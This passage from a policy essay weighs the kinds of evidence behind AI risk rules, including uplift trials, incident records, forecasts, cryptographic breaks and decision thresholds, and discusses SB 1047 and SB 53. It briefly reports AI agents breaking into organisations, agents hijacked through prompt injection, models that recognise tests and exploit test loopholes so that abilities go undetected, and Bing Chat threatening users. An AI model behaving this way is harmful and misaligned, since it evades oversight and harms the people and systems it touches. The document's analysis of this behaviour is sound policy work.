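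The usual reply is that nothing passes without a shock, and that an imperfect rule is better than none. The record in Washington supports this. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had been pending for more than eight months when the order was issued, and the administration had dismissed AI safety measures until Mythos. The Action Plan's request for work on incidents took ten months to lead to a workshop, while the practices came less than three months after the first disclosure.

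The reply is too strong as a general claim. The EU adopted its duties in 2024, and California and New York passed their frontier AI laws in 2025, all before either event. Shocks seem to matter most where the people in charge oppose regulation and need a reason to change their minds.

Legislators can also decide what a rule should cover before an incident prompts them to pass it. NIST's May workshop covered a wider range of incidents than the October practices, and a legislature with an equally broad draft ready could pass it after any of those incidents. Voluntary guidance suits the first months after an incident because agencies can correct it easily. The October document is labelled version 1.0, and the agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details. A statute is much harder to correct, so one passed soon after an incident should set a general duty, such as keeping agents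 under control during testing, and require a review after two or three years.

A general duty written in advance also has a weakness. The AI Act gives the Commission powers broad enough to ask about agent intrusions, but it also contains an exemption for testing that may now protect the companies from a fine.

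## What kinds of evidence show that a risk is real, and how strong is each?

The rules described so far rest on very different kinds of evidence. Researchers had demonstrated data poisoning years before the AI Act named it, the October practices followed a handful of break-ins, and companies tightened security around some models because tests couldn't rule out that those models would help someone make a biological weapon. These kinds of evidence are useful for different questions, so a rule-maker can have plenty of evidence and still lack the kind that a particular rule needs.

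| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What a rule-maker can base on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrated attack | The weakness exists in the system attacked | How many people will use it, and how much harm follows | A duty to test for that attack |
| Controlled test of models | How a model performs on set tasks | Other tasks, and opponents who adapt | A trigger for stronger safeguards |
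| Uplift study | Whether a model changed what certain people could do | Later models and more skilled users | How strict safeguards against misuse should be for now |
| Incident records | Harm has happened, and by what route | How common it is | Fixes for known causes, and a duty to report |
| Expert judgement and forecasts | What informed people expect where data are missing | Whether they are right | Provisional priorities with a date for review |
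| Theoretical argument | How a harm could come about | How likely it is | Research funding and cheap precautions |

### One success is enough

One successful demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, includes an example from a real laboratory in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. This example doesn't show how often the procedure would work, or whether a person without training could have set up the robot.

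A failed demonstration is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If a team spends a week attacking a system without success, the system may be secure, or the team may have missed a vulnerability.

### Why a good test result can mislead

Controlled tests give many models the same tasks, so they can be used to rank models and track progress. On ABC-Bench, whose tasks combine biology with programming, leading models already match or exceed human experts. But the published scores leave out questions that a model refused to answer, so they measure what it can do when it does not refuse. This is useful for judging the danger of stolen weights. A regulator who wants to know what an ordinary user can get from the product needs scores that count refusals.

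A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result.

Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do, a problem known as poor elicitation. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a clear case. Researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The first runs ended with messages that the cipher was too hard. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a good deal of prompting, and later sent three more short messages asking for serious research. Within days the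 model had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though only on a weakened version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have reported that the model couldn't improve on existing attacks.

Outsiders often can't repeat a company's or government's test, because the questions are secret or the model is unreleased. The classified benchmark behind the White House framework is an extreme case. Published results can also take time to check. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was correct.

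These weaknesses mostly make tests understate what a model can do. Testers prove that a dangerous ability exists when they bring it out, but if they find nothing, they may have missed an ability that is there. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies therefore added safeguards in 2025 without proof of danger.

### What do 300 clean tests prove?

Even a perfect score on an honest test leaves room for failure. Suppose a company sends its agent 300 malicious messages and the agent resists them all. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

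(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound for 300 clean tests is 1%. At that rate, an agent that receives 20,000 such messages a year would let 200 attacks through, yet it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. The company would need 30,000 clean tests to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

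The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 messages are ten attacks, each reworded 30 times, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the company has in effect run only ten tests, and the exact bound is about 26%.

The 3/n rule works for accidents, where nobody chooses the inputs, but not for attackers who adapt, because its bound covers only messages drawn from the same mix as the test. If one wording in 5,000 beats the agent, a random sample of 300 would miss every such wording about 94% of the time. An attacker with a program that tries 20,000 wordings would expect to find four, and could then send them to every company that uses the agent. In the American government's hijacking tests, attacks written for one model worked far more often than published ones, and more tests with the published attacks would not have revealed that.

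### A trial with 153 novices

An uplift study tests people using a model, which is closer to the misuse that worries officials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest one in a physical biology laboratory, which ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

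Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

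The study's preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). Among people who kept up their attendance, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached that step. The researchers chose some of the analyses after seeing the data, and with this many comparisons a few will look good by luck, but a lead on 21 of 22 steps is hard to dismiss.

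Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong.

### What does the null result rule out?

The trial rules out less than its headline result suggests because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the lower rates they found, the trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, or 73% if AI had tripled the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and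 a half.

The trial is strong evidence against the large effect that the researchers had allowed for. If 40% of the AI group had been able to finish, a result of only four successes out of 77 would have been extremely unlikely. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, and probably no more than 2.6 times. An official could fairly conclude that the models of that summer didn't turn ordinary novices into virologists in eight weeks. But the trial gave participants a working laboratory and didn't require them to buy materials, and it doesn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists.

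The result has also become dated. METR (2026), one of whose staff helped to run the trial, reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that mid-2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They also re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, and found that only 29 of the 56 people in the AI group originally counted as choosing the right materials had a plan that could have worked. Many of the 56 had ordered a batch of DNA pieces that included the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, which would make poor laboratory skill a smaller obstacle than the original count suggested. People with a sound plan were perhaps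 also better in the laboratory, in which case 41% would overestimate the rate for everyone else.

Studies of computer-based tasks give very different results from the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the trial with a later study of digital biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Neither study's result can be used as a substitute for the other's.

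The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while a company may have days between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. METR proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run for each model. That works if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not if anyone can download the weights.

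In the meantime, companies rely on weaker evidence. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory and that the result wasn't statistically significant, but the company still used it as one input to its risk assessment. A trial like this might detect a large difference between two models but would easily miss a moderate one.

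### Counting incidents

Incident records show what has gone wrong outside a test, and how. For example, Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations, which showed without a forecast that a misconfigured internet connection could lead to an intrusion.

Records can show that a harm has happened, but they are much worse at showing how common it is. Victims may not know that AI was involved, and companies have reasons not to disclose incidents. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how widespread or severe they are.

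Incident records also usually omit the total amount of use, which is needed to calculate a rate. Suppose a register lists 20 hijacked agents one year and 60 the next. If companies ran five times as many agents in the second year, reported hijackings per agent fell by 40%. If a new law doubled the share of cases that companies report, the true number of hijackings rose by only half. Readers can't tell from the register alone which of these happened.

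Counting entries in an incident database can also overstate harm if hazards aren't separated from incidents. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes an entry on Anthropic's cryptography research, titled *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). According to its AI-generated summary, the research compromised no production systems, but a raw count of entries would add this defensive research to the total of harms.

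Until companies report how many tasks their AI agents ran, a short list of incidents is poor evidence that a risk is small. A reporting rule could fix part of this problem by requiring companies to disclose that number along with the number of tasks that went wrong.

### How good are the experts?

Hong and colleagues' trial also provided a rare check on expert judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's result. The group included experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions).

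| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the work best but were the least accurate, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is for beginners. There were only 17 of them, and this was one trial, which is too little evidence to conclude that regulators should consult generalists instead.

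Forecasts of disasters are harder to check. The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters saw the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, that outcome will be consistent with both ends of the original range.

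Forecasts are more useful when people commit in advance to what a result would mean. The forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. A government could decide now to review its rules if that happened, and avoid arguing afterwards about what the result meant.

### When there is only theory

For some risks, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control, there is nothing to measure. Jackson and colleagues find that work on catastrophic risks from AI is still mostly qualitative, with few ways to assign probabilities to its scenarios or compare them. Nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of rare disasters since the 1970s by breaking them into steps and combining the probabilities. This method is hard to apply to AI because uncertainty about each step compounds. If a disaster takes four steps,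 and experts put the chance of each, given the earlier ones, between 10% and 50%, the chance of the whole sequence lies between 0.01% and 6.25%, a 625-fold range. Experts may also have missed a different route to the same disaster.

Theoretical arguments are stronger evidence when they explain a mechanism. Because language models process instructions and other content together, people had reason to expect that prompt injection would keep working despite each new filter, and so far it has. Rule-makers can conclude from an argument like this that they shouldn't wait for a complete fix, but they can't get a failure rate from it.

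### How cryptographers settle the matter

Cryptographers, like AI developers, can't prove outright that most of their systems are secure. They measure a system's strength by how much computation the best known attack needs. This is usually written as a power of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles the work.

The attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, shows how decisive an attack can be as evidence. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK on 14 May as one of nine candidates remaining after 18 months of evaluation. On 28 July Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher, for roughly $100,000. It exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. The table combines Anthropic's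 estimates for the smallest version of HAWK with those in *Beyond LWE* (2026) for the other two.

| Version | Steps to recover a key, before | Steps after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The attack cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million, so a single server could do it in hours. The larger versions remained far too hard for anyone to break. Yet HAWK was out of NIST's process the next day, 29 July, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026). No one had to estimate how many criminals might try the attack, or wait for a victim. HAWK's designers, who had known of the attack since June, could have restored the lost strength by doubling the size of the keys, but that would have removed much of the scheme's appeal.

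By the same measure, a more alarming result that November was not a practical threat. Anthropic had found a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST has adopted to protect data against quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than expected as one kind of problem gets larger. At the sizes in use, however, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level that each application can support. On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed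 Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

This way of settling disputes depends on publication. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies didn't release the attacks. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Valsorda may well be right, but even a cryptography engineer had to infer this from the wording of the official advice because there was no attack to examine.

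### What does AI security lack?

Cryptographers agree on what counts as a break. If someone without the key can forge a signature, the signature method has failed, and anyone can check the forgery. Whether an AI agent has failed depends on the measure used, as the results of Gray Swan's competition showed.

Cryptographers can study the same cipher for decades. AES has been public and unchanged since 2001, so 25 years of failed attacks all count as evidence that it is secure. AI companies keep the weights of their leading models private and replace the models within months, and much of the evidence about one version no longer applies once it is replaced.

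AI testers tend to report how often an attack worked, but less often how much time and money it took to find. Reporting this would require no new science. For example, testers could state that the cheapest known way to make an agent leak a file took two specialists 30 hours and $4,000 of computing, without access to the weights. A buyer could compare that with the value of the files. In cryptography, CIRG similarly asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. If a company reports only that it found nothing, readers can't tell whether it searched for an afternoon or a year.

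Key length is the hardest part of cryptography to copy in AI security. A longer key usually adds little work for users and multiplies the attacker's work enormously, but nobody has found an equivalent setting for a language model. Regulators also can't treat a broken model the way NIST's process treated HAWK, because every model in the competition failed at least once and the same treatment would leave none to buy.

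The effort an attack requires is also useful evidence for only some risks, such as prompt injection and the theft of model weights, where an attacker has to work to get in. It is weak evidence of how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, and it is no evidence of the risk that an agent breaks into a company on its own, with no human attacker.

The best known attack is only as good as the search that found it. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before a model weakened it in 60 hours. Any figure for the cost of attacking an AI system would therefore need to include the date and the models used to search for attacks.

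## How much evidence is enough to justify a rule?

Governments often have to choose between making a rule before they understand a risk well and waiting for studies that, like the trial with 153 novices, may be out of date by the time they finish. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of choice the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

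Evidence about AI arrives slowly, partly because companies keep much of it private, including what they trained a model on and what went wrong during development. Some harms also appear only when a model is in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, though their benchmark scores hardly changed.

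### When is it better to act than to wait?

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would make companies test their AI agents against a new kind of attack. A study will settle whether the attack is a real danger, but it will take two years. The decision depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that the risk is real.
- C is the cost of the rule.
- e is the share of the harm that the rule would prevent.
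- D is the harm that a real risk would cause during the two years without a rule.

A government that waits and finds that the risk is real will adopt the rule then, so it pays C in either case. The total losses are:

| | The risk is real | The risk is not real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act now | C + (1 − e) × D | C |
| Wait | C + D | 0 |

Acting now therefore saves e × D if the risk is real and wastes C if it isn't. Weighting each result by its probability, acting now is better when

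p × e × D > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + e × D)

If a rule costs $60 million and prevents half of a $400 million harm, the probability threshold for justifying it is 60 / (60 + 200), or about 23%. If the harm is $4 billion, the threshold falls to about 3%. In both cases, the government can justify the rule without believing that the harm is more likely than not.

The formula can also show which disagreements matter. Suppose one official puts the probability at 5% and another at 20%. Both should wait if the harm is $400 million and act if it is $4 billion, so studying the size of the harm would help them more than arguing about its probability. But when estimates of the probability differ 200-fold, as the forecasts of a human-caused outbreak did, the formula may not settle whether to act.

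### What happens when the assumptions change?

The calculation assumes that the study is free and conclusive, that the government can't recover the cost of a useless rule, and that the rule would cost the same later. None of these is likely to be exactly true. The table starts from the $400 million example and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 23% |
| Waiting requires a $10 million study that acting now would make unnecessary | 19% |
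| The study has only a 36% chance of recognising a real risk, and a missed risk does another $1 billion of harm | 11% |
| Companies recover half the cost if the government repeals the rule | 13% |
| The government fails to repeal a useless rule, which wastes another $60 million | 38% |
| The rule would cost twice as much if adopted later | 19% |
| The rule would cost half as much if adopted later | 26% |

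The price of the study matters only if acting now makes the study unnecessary, because otherwise the government pays for it whether it acts now or waits.

An unreliable study makes waiting less attractive, because the government may wait two years and still get the wrong answer. The 36% in the table is the chance the trial with novices had of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. False alarms also make waiting less attractive, because a government that waits may still pay for a useless rule.

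The costs of some rules are easier to recover than others. A company can stop filing a report once the rule requiring it is repealed, but it can't recover the sales it lost while a ban kept its product off the market. An expiry date makes more of a rule's cost recoverable, and less is recoverable if lawmakers forget to repeal the rule.

Acting later could cost less if engineers find cheaper ways to comply, or more if companies have to rebuild products that millions of people already use. Waiting can also show which remedy works, a benefit that the formula doesn't include.

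### The case for a high standard

Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, September 2024) that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard, because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. In the formula's terms, legislators may overestimate e and underestimate C. The researchers pointed out that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in the AI Act and in the American executive order then in force.

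They still wanted more research, more transparency from developers, reporting of harms after release and perhaps a registry of capable models. But their statement doesn't define "highly committal", so both sides of a dispute over a particular bill could cite it.

They also wanted studies to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people already face. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied this idea to models whose weights anyone can download. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and scams, and found that past studies mostly hadn't measured the marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of their method:

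1. Specify the threat.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Present evidence of the added risk.
5. Assess how hard it is to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, suppose phishing costs a country $100 million a year, and losses rise to $110 million after a company releases an open model. D should include only the losses the model added, which are at most $10 million, and less if criminals could have used another chatbot instead.

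Testing how much risk a new model adds is sound for a single decision, but it can mislead over a series of them. If ten models each raise a risk by 10% over the model before, every release looks minor, yet the risk ends up at about 2.6 times its original level. Regulators can avoid this by measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of the models existed.

The comparison is also hard to make in practice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Even a good comparison at release can't show how much harm will follow, because users can later train the safeguards out of an open model. A government can repeal a mistaken rule, but Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can't take back weights once they are public.

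### What if the evidence is missing for a reason?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can stop anyone from collecting it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Outside researchers couldn't learn from the failure, and no law required Microsoft to help them.

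A clean record can also give false comfort. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the earlier calculation for clean tests, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) covers both histories in more detail. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year, cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet. The companies settled with American states in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over the next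 25 years.

The oil industry also had early warning. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

The parallels with tobacco and oil companies fit some AI risks better than others. Tobacco companies had the crucial evidence and hid it, but much of the evidence on whether an AI system could escape human control does not exist. Several AI companies have published unfavorable test results for their own models, and the California report says it does not attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to them. The history is therefore a strong argument for requiring companies to disclose what they know, but a much weaker one for banning their products.

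### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce information. They propose 15 measures:

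- **A public body:** governments set up institutes to study risks and evaluate systems.
- **Basic records:** developers register their frontier models and document each model's purpose and scale, the computing resources they use, their security measures and any shutdown procedures.
- **Risk and harm:** developers assess risks, plan how to reduce them, monitor models after release, report incidents and label AI-generated content.
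- **Outside scrutiny:** independent assessors examine the models, the law protects whistleblowers, the public can read redacted records, and courts can compare a developer's records with those of its peers.

In a February 2025 count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and partly adopted five more. China had fully adopted three. The UK and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute. No country had given courts the power to compare records. The American figure is now out of date because state laws such as SB 53 have introduced several of the measures.

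Developers may find these duties burdensome, but Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work. Another worry is that reports will lead to stricter rules. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

A company that must report every danger it finds has a reason not to look. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning engineers that an opposing lawyer could use their emails about design flaws in court. A duty to report therefore works best alongside a duty to investigate, which adds expense.

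People who disagree about the dangers of AI often agree on gathering evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that weak evidence calls for independent risk assessments and incident reporting. When nobody can estimate the probability of a risk, it suggests setting priorities by how severe and plausible the risk is and whether safeguards are feasible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which is much more sceptical of catastrophic risk, also makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

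### Should developers have to prove safety first?

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental and health law, supports acting before anyone has proved harm. In stronger versions, whoever wants to do something risky has to show that it is safe. Critics object that the principle ignores the benefits of new technology. It can also support either delaying or releasing the same model, because delaying one that finds software flaws keeps it from criminals but also from a hospital that could have used it to fix its systems.

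Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that precaution can pass a cost-benefit test when harm spreads through connected systems, because delay then multiplies the harm while the burdens of acting early often only add up. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. They would let regulators tighten a standard based on interim red-teaming results, without waiting for a full study.

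The formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a rule costs $60 million and prevents half the harm, which is $10 million in the first month:

| Length of study | Threshold if harm stays at $10 million a month | Threshold if harm doubles every month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 75% | 44% |
| 6 months | 67% | 16% |
| 8 months | 60% | 4.5% |

The argument depends on the harm spreading. The harm could grow in this way if a worm makes one email assistant infect others, as Greshake and colleagues described, but probably wouldn't if a model helps forgers one at a time. Kolt and colleagues therefore advise regulators to look at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, and leave the exact thresholds to future work.

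Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue the opposite in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They think a measure needs stronger justification the more of these three features it has: it anticipates harm that nobody has demonstrated, it burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order banning a model because criminals might misuse it would have all three.

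They also doubt that restricting models achieves much. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction delays access by a few months, and the government would need harsher restrictions to prolong the delay. They would rather invest in resilience, by helping hospitals and power companies find flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, then gave up most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

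Kapoor and Narayanan are right that e is small for a restriction that others can easily get around. But a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it, as the organisations with early access to Mythos did. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time, and that governments have so far done little to build resilience. A government that rejects restrictions in favour of resilience still has to fund that resilience.

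### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can write a rule now that takes effect only when a model shows a specified capability. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues proposed a similar blueprint, which would set out policy responses to possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will appear could still agree on how to respond if it does.

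A trigger lowers the threshold because companies pay only if it goes off. In the $400 million example, suppose the capability test triggers the rule in 80% of cases where the risk is real and 10% of cases where it isn't. The expected waste falls from $60 million to $6 million, and the expected saving from $200 million to $160 million. The threshold is then 6 / (6 + 160), or about 3.6%, compared with 23% for a rule that applies at once.

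The drawback is that the rule's protection depends on how well the test works. If models recognise that they are being tested and hide their capabilities, the test might detect only 20% of real dangers. The rule would still be worth having, because the threshold would still be only 13%, but it would leave people unprotected from four in five of those dangers. Legislators would therefore need a second trigger, such as a serious incident, and a date for reviewing the test.

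### California's veto

In 2024, the dispute over evidence decided whether California's SB 1047 became law. The bill would have covered developers that spent more than $100 million on a model. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that it would have required them to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off models they controlled. The attorney general could also have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Bustamante records that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, substantially amended it in August after advice from industry. It then passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

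Opponents said SB 1047 addressed harms nobody had seen. Casper and colleagues quote a letter from members of Congress who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Transformer's *What would evidence based AI policy* reported a sudden increase in calls for evidence-based policy and described them as implied criticism of the bill. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published their statement five days before the governor's decision on the bill.

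In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September, Newsom (2024) rejected the bill but not the case for acting early. The governor wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but also that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". His main complaint was that the bill covered the largest and most expensive models even when people used them for simple tasks, and missed smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

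Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill would mainly have made developers write, publish and follow a safety plan. He found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's message, which said that the state must adopt safety protocols.

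Newsom's objection to the size threshold is more convincing for some parts of the bill than for others. A threshold that covers the wrong developer can impose serious costs on it if the law creates liability or requires a shutdown system, but only some paperwork if the law just requires a plan. Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds for process rules for this reason. The bill combined duties that needed different amounts of evidence to justify them, and the governor had to accept or reject them together.

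### The report that followed

Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders for advice, and their group published its final report in June 2025. At least five of those involved had also signed the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy. The report takes no position on any bill, but it defines evidence more broadly than many opponents of SB 1047 had. Besides observed harm, it counts historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, whose damage people can predict without seeing one explode.

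A rule can cost more to adopt later because early design choices are hard to reverse. The internet's designers built its basic protocols for a small group of users who trusted one another. In 1988, a graduate student's program spread to 5–10% of connected computers in a day, although he had meant only to count them. By the time the internet became a commercial network, the weaknesses were built in.

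The report found that evidence had grown since the veto, and even between its draft in March 2025 and the final version. It cited the stricter protections Anthropic adopted in May 2025 and OpenAI's expectation that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. These were the companies' own assessments, but the report's recommendations didn't depend on their being right. It favoured transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which help show whether such warnings are correct. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the final version was published.

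### What do courts require?

Courts in the United States generally demand less evidence from a legislature than from an agency. An ordinary economic law can survive even if legislators relied on reasonable speculation, but an agency has to show its reasoning. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that regulators had acted unlawfully when they dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. An agency that makes or repeals a rule must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts support its decision, and it can't simply cite "substantial uncertainty".

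The law that gives an agency its powers can set a higher standard. In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, which causes cancer, because the agency hadn't first found a significant risk. The lead opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. It did not require scientific certainty. Since the Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies on what an unclear statute means. An American AI regulator would therefore need a clear grant of power as well as good evidence.

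Reporting duties must also satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. According to the California report, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty isn't unduly burdensome. A law requiring companies to report how many times an agent broke into another system is therefore more likely to be upheld than one requiring them to publish their opinions on whether their models threaten humanity.

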